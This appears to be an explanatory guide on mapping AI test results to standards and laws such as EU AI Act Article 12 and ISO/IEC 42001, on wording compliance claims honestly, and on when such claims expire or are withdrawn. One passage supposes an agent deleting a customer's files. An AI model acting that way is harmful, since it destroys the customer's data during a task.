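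In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the proposal. The major labs already test their models and use third parties, so Mowshowitz asks what happens when a model does badly. Under an earlier Anthropic draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support, according to a statement by the company's head of federal affairs quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

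An evaluator such as METR can report what it thinks the risks are, but a court would also need to know what counts as dangerous and which safeguards are sufficient.

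## Mapping test results to standards and laws

An evidence record shows which tests a product passed, but customers and regulators usually want to know whether it meets a particular standard or law. Vendors often answer with a crosswalk, a table that matches controls or test results to the requirements of a standard or law. To fill one in honestly, the vendor should first record what guarantee a test showed, in its own words, and only then look for a requirement that the guarantee meets:

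1. Write down what the test showed, including the product version, the configuration and the range of inputs. Don't borrow terms from the standard or law.
2. Open the text of the requirement itself, not a summary, and split it into parts that could fail separately.
3. For each part, try to describe a product that has the guarantee but breaks the requirement. If such a product is possible, the guarantee does not meet that part.

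Test writers still have to start from a requirement to know what to test. But a test often shows less than its author intended, and vendors often reuse its results to claim compliance with a law the author didn't consider.

Suppose a compliance manager starts with the law instead of the guarantee. She lists the law's articles and looks for a feature of the agent platform to match each one. For an article about record-keeping, she writes "hash chain" because the platform has a hash-chained log. A large product nearly always has some feature with a related name, so she can fill the table without deciding whether any feature does what the article requires. If she had started with the guarantee, "the verifier detects altered or deleted records in the middle of the log", she would have had to find something about alteration or deletion in the article.

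*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a NIST report on cybersecurity and privacy, observes that many mappings mark two items as related without specifying how. For example, a mapping might link one standard's "Identity Governance" control to another's "Account Management" control without specifying whether the two are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. Such a mapping saves a little time by pointing to text that may be relevant, but its users still have to read both documents. The report recommends stating a mapping's purpose, its assumptions and the kind of relationship it records.

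### Five possible entries

Five entries are enough for most crosswalks between test results and requirements. In the examples below, the guarantee is "The platform writes a log entry for every tool call, including failed calls."

| Entry | Condition | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Meets in full | No product with the guarantee could break the requirement | The platform shall log every failed tool call |
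| Meets in part | The guarantee settles at least one part of the requirement and leaves another open | The platform shall log every tool call and every change to its policies |
| Supports but does not meet | The guarantee settles no part, but makes the requirement easier to meet or the evidence for it more reliable | The company shall review its logs every month |
| Not addressed | The product has no feature meant to meet the requirement | The platform shall encrypt its logs (and it has no encryption) |
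| Not tested | The product has a relevant feature, but no test has checked it | The platform shall delete records after 90 days (and it has an untested deletion tool) |

If a test found a failure, the row should say so instead of using any of these entries.

Vendors will be tempted to write "meets in part" where only "supports" is true, so whoever fills in the table should quote the words of the requirement that the guarantee satisfies. If there are no such words, the entry is at most "supports". The difference between "not addressed" and "not tested" matters to buyers because they can ask for a test if a requirement is "not tested", but need another product if it is "not addressed".

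"Meets in full" means that the requirement is met if the guarantee holds. The label does not make the test behind the guarantee any more certain. A guarantee that failures are rare cannot meet an outright prohibition in full.

NIST's report has its own list of relationships, which includes "supports", "identical", "equivalent" and "contrary", according to Cyber Compliance Watch. These relationships compare one document with another, so a "not tested" label is unnecessary.

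### Tamper evidence and Article 12

The hash-chain tests described earlier can establish that the verifier detects altered or deleted records in the middle of the log. An obvious provision to map this guarantee to is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, on record-keeping.

The first of three paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ...". The second requires the system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring its operation. The third lists four items that remote biometric identification systems must record, such as the start and end of each use.

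None of the three paragraphs mentions tamper evidence, hashes, or altering or deleting records. The closest term is "traceability", which the second paragraph gives as the aim of logging. One could argue that a log is useless for tracing if an operator can secretly edit it, and a court or a future harmonised standard might agree. Even then, tamper evidence would not be enough for traceability, because the system would also have to record the right events.

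Suppose a company uses the agent platform to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and the log covers only the agents' actions. The crosswalk for this one guarantee would be:

| Part of Article 12 | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1: automatic recording of events | Not tested | The verifier would accept a log that somebody wrote by hand with correct hashes |
| 1: over the lifetime of the system | Not tested | The tests used short logs from a single session |
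| 2(a): events relevant to identifying risks | Supports | Investigators can rely more on the records they have, but the relevant events may be missing |
| 2(a): events relevant to identifying substantial modifications | Not addressed | The log does not cover changes to the system, such as a new model |
| 2(b): events relevant to monitoring after sale | Supports | As for risks |
| 2(c): events relevant to monitoring operation | Supports | As for risks |
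| 3(a)–(d): items for remote biometric identification | Does not apply | The system screens job applicants |

Six parts of the article apply. The guarantee supports three of them but does not fully or partly meet any. A strict reader might dispute even that support, because the article's second paragraph concerns what the system can record, not whether anyone can trust the records later.

The earlier test, which counts log entries for five scripted tool calls, is much simpler than checking hashes and more useful for Article 12. If the platform passed it, the first row would become "meets in part", because tool calls are not the only events.

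Better tests for the second paragraph would start from its purposes. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, suggests that a log of each use of the model, with details of the circumstances, can serve all three. Engineers could use the log to find inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, detect gradual changes in performance and monitor the system's operation. A tester could feed in an application that is known to cause an error, then ask a colleague to find that application using only the log. If the colleague found it, that would justify "meets in part" for identifying risks.

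The threshold for "meets in full" is open to dispute. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check something. On this view, even a perfect record of the agents' actions would be insufficient if it left out how the recruiter oversaw them. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 does not mention delegation or oversight roles, but the phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" leaves room for it. Until a standard on logging settles this, a vendor should be very reluctant to enter "meets in full" for the second paragraph.

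### Microsoft's regulatory table

The conformance guide for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a table that matches conformance levels to regulations. The row for "EU AI Act Art. 12 (tamper-evident logging)" gives Baseline as the minimum level and lists the hash-chained audit log under "What AGT conformance satisfies".

Microsoft calls the table "indicative" and tells readers that their legal team decides what is sufficient. With that warning, the table is a useful starting point for a company's lawyer, who may know the AI Act well but not which of the toolkit's 17 requirements to ask about. An engineer can also use it to see which features a regulated customer is likely to care about.

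However, the row is easy to misread. It has "Tamper-evident logging" where a reader would expect the article's title, "Record-keeping", so the law appears to require tamper evidence. According to the column heading, the product satisfies this requirement. If a salesperson copied the row onto a slide without the warning, customers would reasonably conclude that passing the Baseline tests meant complying with Article 12.

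Other rows have similar problems. For Article 9, on risk management, the table lists the policy engine's coverage of high-risk actions. But Article 9 requires a whole risk management system, including estimates of the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a policy engine could be at most one of the resulting measures. For Article 14, on human oversight, the table lists decisions to postpone an action or seek further authorisation, "wired to human approval flows". Tests can show that the toolkit produces those decisions, but the customer has to supply the people who review the actions. The last row pairs the AI Act as a whole with DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, and names no article of either, so readers can't check the mapping against a specific provision.

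Microsoft could remove most of the risk by heading the column "May help with", using the law's own titles for the articles and adding one of the five entries to each row. The entry for Article 12 would then be "supports but does not meet", which is less impressive but still a good reason to want a hash chain.

### From a component to the whole system

Article 12 applies to high-risk AI systems, whereas the toolkit is a component that other companies build into their systems. A component can have a guarantee *G* that contributes to a legal requirement *R*, but *R* usually follows only if certain conditions about the rest of the system also hold:

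(*G* and *C*₁ and *C*₂ and … and *C*ₙ) → *R*

The component's vendor can test *G*. The conditions depend on the companies that build and use the system, and there are three main kinds.

The platform may log every action that passes through it, but a customer can configure an agent to connect directly to a database and bypass it. The log's usefulness also depends on the surrounding organisation. A verifier detects a deleted record only if somebody runs it, and the company benefits only if somebody investigates when the verifier rejects a log.

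The remaining conditions concern the intended use. A company that screens job applicants with the platform has duties under Article 12, while one that uses the same build to draft marketing emails may have none. The level of traceability a high-risk system needs also depends on its intended purpose. According to the definitions reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, this purpose includes the context and conditions of use stated in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A vendor's advertising can therefore help determine which legal requirements its product has to meet.

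Missing facts about a system tend to make it look compliant. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) sets out what a program would need to judge compliance automatically. For the AI Act, its input would have to include the system's data practices, human oversight, accuracy, intended use and whether it is open source. If one of these were missing, the program could call a non-compliant system compliant, because the missing fact could be the one that shows a violation. The information would also have to be current, since a system can change right after the assessment. The paper describes a design for future software and does not test an existing program, but a person who fills in a crosswalk from a component's test results can make the same mistake.

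Machine-readable evidence still has this problem. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' OSCAL method covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act but leaves out the organisational duties in Articles 16 and 17. They also note that a hospital or vendor using someone else's published model, as in their medical trial, would still have to demonstrate conformity for its own deployment.

A component vendor can help by listing the conditions beside each entry in its crosswalk, so that the company building the system can check them one by one. The vendor knows best which settings would undermine its guarantee, so leaving customers to work this out wastes time.

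### COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI is an open-source suite that ties benchmarks for language models to the AI Act. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, describe the first version, which came from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. They built it in four steps:

1. They took six ethical principles from the Act's preamble, such as transparency and technical robustness, and gathered the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models under them.
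2. They translated these into technical requirements for a language model. The principle of human agency and oversight produced none, because it concerns how people deploy the whole system.
3. They chose existing benchmarks for each technical requirement. For robustness, for example, one benchmark measures how much a model's exam results change when the questions contain spelling errors or are in a different dialect.
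4. They converted every result to a score between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores.

Of the 12 models tested, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B shared the lowest, 0.72. All scored at least 0.96 on societal and environmental well-being, mostly because they rarely produced toxic text. None scored above 0.68 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

All 12 models scored 0 for traceability because none came with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-generated. The Act requires providers to mark such text in a machine-readable way, so this is a real gap in the models, although a company could add the marking elsewhere in its product. All 12 also scored 1 for protecting users' privacy. The researchers tested this by checking whether each model would reveal particular people's details from one public dataset. None did,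 but the researchers did not know what most of the models had been trained on. Guldimann and colleagues call such benchmarks largely ineffective, so "not tested" would be a more accurate entry in a crosswalk than a perfect score.

The researchers evaluated each model in isolation, so the scores are limited evidence about a finished system. One benchmark consists of 74 scenarios in which the model should deny being human. The corresponding article requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system. A website could meet that requirement with a clear notice above the chat window, even if its model did badly on the benchmark.

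Some scores also measure something the Act does not require. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and evaluation results. COMPL-AI covers this with tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, so a more capable model gets a higher score. But whether a developer meets the obligation depends on its documentation, not on how capable the model is. Similarly, COMPL-AI covers the requirement that people can interpret a system's output by testing calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that this misses parts of interpretability. Loose matches like this result from starting with the law and looking for an available benchmark. To their credit, they left explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcomes) unscored because they found no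 suitable benchmark.

Averaging can also hide a failure to comply. Guldimann and colleagues use a simple average because the Act does not rank its requirements. But a provider has to meet every requirement that applies, and in an average, a high score for avoiding toxic text can make up for a zero on watermarking. Marino and Lane also object that a developer can't tell from a single overall score what to fix.

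The paper states that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its scores cannot support conclusions about compliance until concrete standards exist. It does conclude that none of the models fully complies with the Act, but mainly because developers disclosed too little about their training, rather than because of the benchmark scores. LatticeFlow AI was less careful in a later announcement, which said that COMPL-AI had found "critical compliance gaps" in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, based on weaknesses in cybersecurity and bias.

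According to the *COMPL-AI* project page from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, as it stood in March 2026, the second version of the suite has harder benchmarks and runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version, even on the same benchmark. The developers were still revising the mapping to the Act, so the tests in use could differ from the published mapping. The page lists no benchmarks for privacy, copyright or watermarking. Dropping uninformative privacy tests is sensible, but it leaves the privacy principle untested.

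The developers also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This will be difficult, given the gaps that Prandi and colleagues found in public benchmarks.

### Errors in published crosswalks

Even a crosswalk that only compares two documents can misstate what they contain. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that NIST's crosswalk from its AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001 uses the final draft of the standard instead of the published edition.

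The crosswalk on NIST's website uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Its title and column heading both read "ISO/IEC FDIS 42001" (Final Draft International Standard). This probably makes little practical difference, because voting on the draft ended on 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023) and the published edition appeared the same month, which left little time for changes. Still, anyone who relies on the crosswalk should compare its clause numbers with the published text.

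Tesseract Academy, which sells audits of such claims, also complains that none of the crosswalk's 281 references is to Annex A. This annex contains the controls that a company seeking certification must declare applicable or not. The crosswalk refers only to the main clauses and to Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls. The complaint is accurate but less serious than the title suggests, because the two annexes have matching numbers, so a reader can usually get from B.6.2.8 to A.6.2.8.

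Tesseract Academy seems to be mistaken in describing the crosswalk as a US government work that anyone may freely reuse, because NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists Microsoft as the provider. The page includes crosswalks submitted by users of the framework. NIST staff check that they reflect the framework accurately, but a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. Calling it "NIST's crosswalk" therefore gives it more authority than NIST does, and a company that wants to build a product on it should check who owns the rights.

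The crosswalk has simpler errors too. It labels B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another, but "Customers" is the label it uses elsewhere for B.10.4, so a reader cannot tell which section that row refers to. It usually labels B.3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" but once labels it "Management review inputs", the title of clause 9.3.2.

Drafts cause confusion in other crosswalks on the same site. One that NIST (2025) lists for ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, names the standard in its title but an earlier draft in its column heading. NIST's older *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) was clearer, warning readers at the top that its target, a standard on AI risk management, was still a final draft. The site now marks it as superseded and offers a 2025 revision that addresses the published edition.

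Researchers make similar mistakes. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues include a table that maps seven concerns to the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. It places logging at control A.6.2.4, but the crosswalk on NIST's site lists event logs at B.6.2.8 and verification and validation at B.6.2.4. For human oversight, the table cites "Govern 6.3", which does not exist because that part of NIST's framework ends at 6.2. A reader who opened the framework would notice this at once, but software that processed the table would copy the error into every compliance file it produced.

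A correct crosswalk can also go out of date. The same paper, from April 2026, gives August 2026 as the date the AI Act's high-risk obligations become binding. The Digital Omnibus made that date obsolete when it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Each crosswalk should therefore name the exact edition of both documents and the date someone last compared them.

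## Wording the claim and keeping it true

A careful crosswalk entry such as "supports but does not meet" can easily become "compliant" on a product page. A template makes this less likely because it has a blank for each fact a salesperson might leave out.

### A template for the claim

> *Product, version and build*, with *configuration*, passed *number* of the *number* applicable tests in *suite and version*. The tests cover *conformance level or list of requirements* of *standard and edition*, but not *exclusions*. *Tester* ran them on *date*. We know of *no failures, or these failures*. The full results are at *location*. This claim expires on *date*, or earlier if *change*.

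The evidence record supplies most of the entries. The exclusions take more thought, since they include waived tests, untested requirements and any settings where the result does not hold. For a requirement with a failure rate, the result should include the number of trials and the upper limit on that rate.

ACGP's *Conformance* (2026), part of a draft protocol for governing AI agents, requires vendors to publish a similar statement. The statement must name the product version, the conformance level, the suite version, the test date and any known limitations. It doesn't have to name the tester, which is a strange omission because ACGP allows both vendors and outsiders to run the suite, and readers will want to know which did.

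### Rewriting "fully compliant with the EU AI Act"

Suppose a vendor's website says, "ExampleAgent is fully compliant with the EU AI Act." The vendor's only evidence is that its hash-chained log passed the five tests described earlier. Those tests support this claim:

> ExampleAgent 4.2.1 (build 8817, default settings) passed all five hash-chain tests in version 1.3 of the suite for standard X, 2026 edition. Our own engineers ran them on 12 November 2026. The verifier accepted an intact log and rejected four logs in which we had altered, deleted or swapped records. The tests cover requirement 12 only, and we do not claim a conformance level. The verifier cannot detect records missing from the end of the log, and we have not tested whether the log contains every action. We know of no failure to meet requirement 12. The results and test files are on our claims page. This claim ends on 12 November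 2027, or earlier if we change the log, the verifier or the default settings. The log can support record-keeping under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but we have not assessed whether any system built on ExampleAgent complies with the Act.

| Original | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "ExampleAgent" | A version, build and settings | Another build might write its log differently |
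| "fully" | One requirement, with the gaps listed | Five tests leave most of standard X unchecked |
| "compliant" | "passed all five hash-chain tests" | Other people can repeat the tests, and a pass does not prove conformance |
| "with the EU AI Act" | Requirement 12 of standard X | The engineers tested a component against a standard, not a whole system against the Act |
| No tester or date | The vendor's engineers, 12 November 2026 | Readers can allow for the vendor's interest and for later changes |
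| No evidence | Results and test files | A customer can rerun the tests |
| No end date | A date and a list of changes | The claim does not outlive the product it describes |

The new claim also uses the phrase "rejected four logs" for what the verifier did, because "detects tampering" would cover kinds of tampering that nobody tried.

In an advertisement, where the full claim won't fit, the vendor could shorten it to "Hash-chained log: passed our own tests against requirement 12 of standard X (2026)" and link to the full version.

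### Phrases that readers confuse

Vendors use the following phrases loosely, and no single rule fixes their meaning for all AI standards. This usage would keep them apart:

| Phrase | What it should mean | What the vendor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to meet | Engineers worked from a named edition of the standard | Design documents that predate the release |
| Aligned with | The vendor compared its product or processes with the document and found that they correspond | A published crosswalk |
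| Self-tested against | The vendor ran named tests itself | The results, including failures |
| Conforms to | The product meets every applicable requirement at a named level | A suitable check for each requirement, and no known failure |
| Certified | An independent body has attested that a named product or system meets the standard | The certificate, its scope and the name of the body |

"Self-tested against" should never appear without a result, because a vendor can self-test a product that fails every test. "Aligned with" is best kept for guidance that has no requirements, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If a standard has requirements, the phrase usually leaves readers wondering which ones the product doesn't meet.

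Even "certified" does not always mean an outsider ran the tests. Kubernetes is widely used software for running applications across many computers, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) runs a conformance programme for products based on it. Vendors test their own products and send in the results. Once CNCF accepts the results, the vendor may use the "Certified Kubernetes" mark but may not say the product was "certified by CNCF". The programme's own publicity is worded less carefully. Kubernetes' *Software Conformance Certification* (2017) invited vendors to submit results for "review and certification by the CNCF".

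### Validated and compliant cryptography

For cryptography, the US government distinguishes more sharply between "validated" and "compliant" products. FIPS 140-3 is its standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. An accredited laboratory tests a module, and a programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security checks the laboratory's work before issuing a numbered certificate. NIST calls a module with this certificate "validated". A product is merely "compliant" if its vendor believes it meets the standard but has not put it through this process.

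The difference seriously affects sales to federal agencies. When an agency has to encrypt data, NIST treats data with unvalidated encryption as unprotected plain text. The encryption may be excellent, but the agency has no independent evidence of that.

A product that contains a validated module is not itself validated. Its vendor may write "FIPS 140-3 Inside" with the certificate number if the vendor has not altered the module. NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. For example, an agent platform could use a validated module to sign a log full of false records. A vendor that builds on someone else's conforming AI component should likewise say that only the component passed.

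NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* requires a validated module and its certificate number for a vendor to call its product "compliant" and use the phrase "FIPS 140-3 Inside". The sentence in NIST's guidance that allows this wording could mislead vendors into thinking that a product with no validated module qualifies.

Validation has limits too. According to NIST, the standard has no requirements for a module's supply chain, and NIST does not check the descriptions vendors write for its public module list. Some certificates also carry caveats, which NIST's *Caveats* describes as conditions or limitations users should weigh before relying on the module.

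The Ada Validation Facility used "compliant" to mean that a compiler had passed the test suite, while NIST uses the word to mean almost the opposite. A vendor therefore has to say what somebody checked, because choosing the right word won't make its claim clear.

### Certificates for organisations

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines the system that governs how a company makes its AI product, not the product itself, so putting the certifier's mark on the product could mislead readers. ISO (2003) warned companies certified to two older management-system standards, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on the environment, not to display their certification marks on products or packaging, or anywhere else that readers might take them as a sign of product conformity.

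ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires a certification mark and its accompanying text to leave no ambiguity about what was certified and by whom, according to a clause quoted by European Accreditation. The same reasoning applies to AI, because ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025).

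ISO's guidance suggests wording for material about a product, such as "The management system governing the provision of this service is ISO 9001 certified". An AI company could adapt this to say "The management system under which we develop ExampleAgent is certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 by *certifier*, for development at our Dublin office." The scope matters because a certificate for the Dublin office does not cover a team in Toronto.

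The phrase "ISO certified" is also misleading because a reader could easily think that ISO did the certifying, but ISO does not certify anybody. "Accredited" is wrong for most companies, because accreditation is the formal recognition that a certifier is competent.

A management-system certificate also does not show that a company obeys the law. *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, a joint statement on food safety by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, explains that certification does not mean that the certifier has verified full regulatory compliance or that the company will never have to recall a product. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could likewise have to withdraw an agent that leaks customer data.

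### Claims before a suite exists

A vendor whose standard has no conformance suite can still make several honest claims:

- It can describe its design intent, for example "We designed the log to meet requirement 12 of the June 2026 draft of standard X, but nobody has tested it."
- It can list the requirements that it has not tested.
- It can report tests that it wrote itself, if it publishes them with the results.
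- It can claim to meet a particular requirement that it has checked in another suitable way, such as an audit.

The statement that a log was designed to meet the standard is also a factual claim. It is false if the engineers first read the standard after they had finished the log. A dated design document would settle whether the claim is true.

The vendor may not claim to conform to the whole standard or to a conformance level if it has left some requirements unchecked. It should also avoid "compliance-ready", because customers can't tell from that term what work remains.

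Some programmes enforce such limits. CNCF lets a vendor certify its product for a version of Kubernetes only if CNCF has released the test program for that version. Vendors may build towards ACGP's "Safety-Critical" level and test against it internally, but they must not advertise conformance to it during the current trial release. This may frustrate a vendor that has already added the stricter controls, but the vendor can presumably still describe those controls individually.

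### What ends a claim

The sentence "Build 8817 passed on 12 November 2026" will always be true if it is true now, but the vendor may soon be selling a different build. The vendor should decide in advance which tests depend on which parts of the product, so that it knows what to rerun after a change.

| Event | Effect on the claim | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model or system prompt | Measured failure rates no longer apply; hash-chain results probably do | All tests of the agent's behaviour, with fresh prompts |
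| New tool | The agent may have a route that bypasses the log | Tests that the platform intercepts and records every action |
| New configuration | The result covers only the tested settings | Tests that depend on the changed settings |
| New edition of the standard | The claim still holds for the old edition | Tests for new and changed requirements |
| Fault found in the suite | A pass on the faulty test no longer counts | The corrected test |
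| Incident | The product may have a fault that the tests missed | The relevant tests, plus a new one based on the incident |

It is hard to know in advance whether a one-line change to a prompt will affect a language model's behaviour, so the vendor should rerun the behaviour tests even after a change that small. If another company hosts the model, the vendor needs to retest on a schedule even when its own code stays the same.

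An incident does not always contradict the claim. For example, an agent might delete a customer's files and the log might record the deletion correctly, as the vendor claimed it would. The customer will care much more about the files than the log, so the vendor should not answer a complaint about lost files by pointing to the log's test results.

### Expiry dates and version rules

An expiry date forces a vendor to retest even if nobody has noticed a relevant change. Gray and colleagues justify these dates on the grounds that the technology, the suite or the specification will probably change. They allow two years for an error-free product and one year for a product with errors. Buyers can follow this rule easily, but two years is a long time for an AI product whose vendor might replace the model several times a year.

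A vendor may use the Certified Kubernetes mark for a given version until 12 months after that version's release or nine months after the next version's, whichever is later. Version 1.27 came out on 11 April 2023 and version 1.28 on 15 August 2023, so certificates for version 1.27 expired on 15 May 2024, nine months after the release of version 1.28. Three weeks before that deadline, Váncsa (2024), in *Your v1.27 Certified Kubernetes Expires May 15, 2024*, forwarded CNCF's warning to the developers of StarlingX, a cloud platform. An engineer replied the next day with test results for version 1.28.

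This rule keeps vendors close to the current standard, which matters because later versions can be stricter. CNCF (2026) announced stricter requirements for version 1.35 in its separate conformance programme for running AI on Kubernetes, so a claim to conform to that programme is incomplete without a version number. One weakness of the rule is that a vendor can keep the mark on an old version without retesting it, as long as the vendor certifies newer versions and offers them to the old version's users. The old version may have changed since it was tested.

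Microsoft takes a third approach in its Agent Governance Toolkit. When the specifications reach version 2.0, claims made under version 1.0 will remain valid for the specifications they covered. This is fair to vendors, because a new edition does not make an old result false. But the rule sets no expiry date for claims and has no provision for changes to the product or for version 1.1 of the audit specification, in which Microsoft plans to extend the hash to five more fields. A buyer who sees "AGT-conformant" without a version could wrongly assume that the log protects those fields.

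The safest rule for AI products is probably to end the claim on a fixed date or when the product changes in a relevant way, whichever comes first. The date could be a year away for a log verifier, but a few months would be more sensible for an agent that uses a model hosted elsewhere. Red Hat's *Certification status maintenance* similarly requires vendors to recertify after each new major version of their product and whenever Red Hat updates its test software, which it does once a year. "Major version" would be too coarse a trigger for an AI agent, because a vendor can ship a new prompt in a minor update.

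A public register should distinguish old results from wrong ones. NIST labels a certificate "historical" if it is more than five years old or if the programme's requirements have since changed, and "revoked" if vendors may no longer cite it as evidence of compliance. NIST scheduled certificates for the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to become historical after 21 September 2026. Vendors may still advertise historical validations, so a buyer who sees "FIPS 140-2 validated" has to look up the certificate's status.

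### Retesting and withdrawing a claim

When the product changes, the vendor can follow these steps:

1. Record the change and list the tests that depend on it.
2. Mark the new build as "not yet tested" on the claims page, and leave the old claim attached to the old build.
3. Run the listed tests, plus a sample of the others in case the change had an unexpected effect.
4. Publish all the results, including failures.
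5. Issue a new claim with the new build, date and exclusions.

When somebody reports a fault, the vendor has to act before it knows whether the report is correct:

1. If the report is credible, suspend the claim and post a notice where the claim appeared.
2. Try to reproduce the fault on the build named in the claim, and ask somebody who did not run the original tests to check the result.
3. If the claim was wrong, withdraw it. Name the affected versions and the requirement, and say whether the product failed from the start or only after a change.
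4. Remove the claim from advertisements and sales material. Tell existing customers, and any body that lists or certified the product.
5. Keep the old claim on the claims page with the withdrawal notice beside it, so that customers who relied on it can find out what happened.
6. Make a new claim only after the corrected product has passed.

If the tests turn out to be too weak but nobody has found a fault in the product, the notice should say that the claim lacks support, not that it was false.

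Existing programmes differ in how quickly a vendor must act. If a user shows that a Certified Kubernetes product fails the tests, the vendor has 30 days from a written notice to submit passing results. If it doesn't submit them, it has another 30 days to remove the mark from its website and marketing. A failing product could therefore display the mark for about 60 days after the notice. That delay may be tolerable for a compatibility problem, but not for an agent that is leaking data.

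ACGP suspends a claim immediately for a critical fault, and gives the vendor 30 days to fix a major fault and 90 days to fix a minor one. But its claims require a perfect score, so a vendor with a minor fault could advertise perfect conformance for 90 days while knowing the claim was false. The vendor should add the fault to its published exclusions at once. ACGP also doesn't say who decides how serious a fault is.

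NIST sends credible reports of problems with a validated module to the laboratory that tested it. The laboratory knows the module best, but it has an interest in defending its own work. NIST therefore also reviews the problem, and works with the body that accredited the laboratory to investigate its methods.

The certifier, not the company, is responsible for decisions to suspend, restore or withdraw the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, according to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers. The certifier is not allowed to recommend specific solutions, so a suspended company has to work out the remedy itself or hire somebody else to help.

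### A checklist for reading someone else's claim

NIST advises buyers of cryptography to ask the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate number, and then compare the letter with the official entry. If the two disagree, the vendor is not offering a validated product. Buyers and regulators can check an AI compliance claim in much the same way:

1. Find out whether the claim is about a product, a component or an organisation.
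2. Compare the version, build and settings in the claim with the ones on offer.
3. Look up the standard's edition and the conformance level, and check that the level includes the requirements you need.
4. Identify who ran the tests and who paid for them.
5. Read the exclusions and known failures before the list of passes.
6. Open the evidence. If the suite is public, rerun at least one test that the product should pass and one with a defect that it should reject.
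7. If the claim mentions a law, ask which article the evidence supports and what the rest of the system has to do.
8. Check the expiry date, and look for the certificate or claim in any public register.
9. Ask what has changed since the test date, including any model that another company hosts.
10. Ask how the vendor would tell you if it withdrew the claim.
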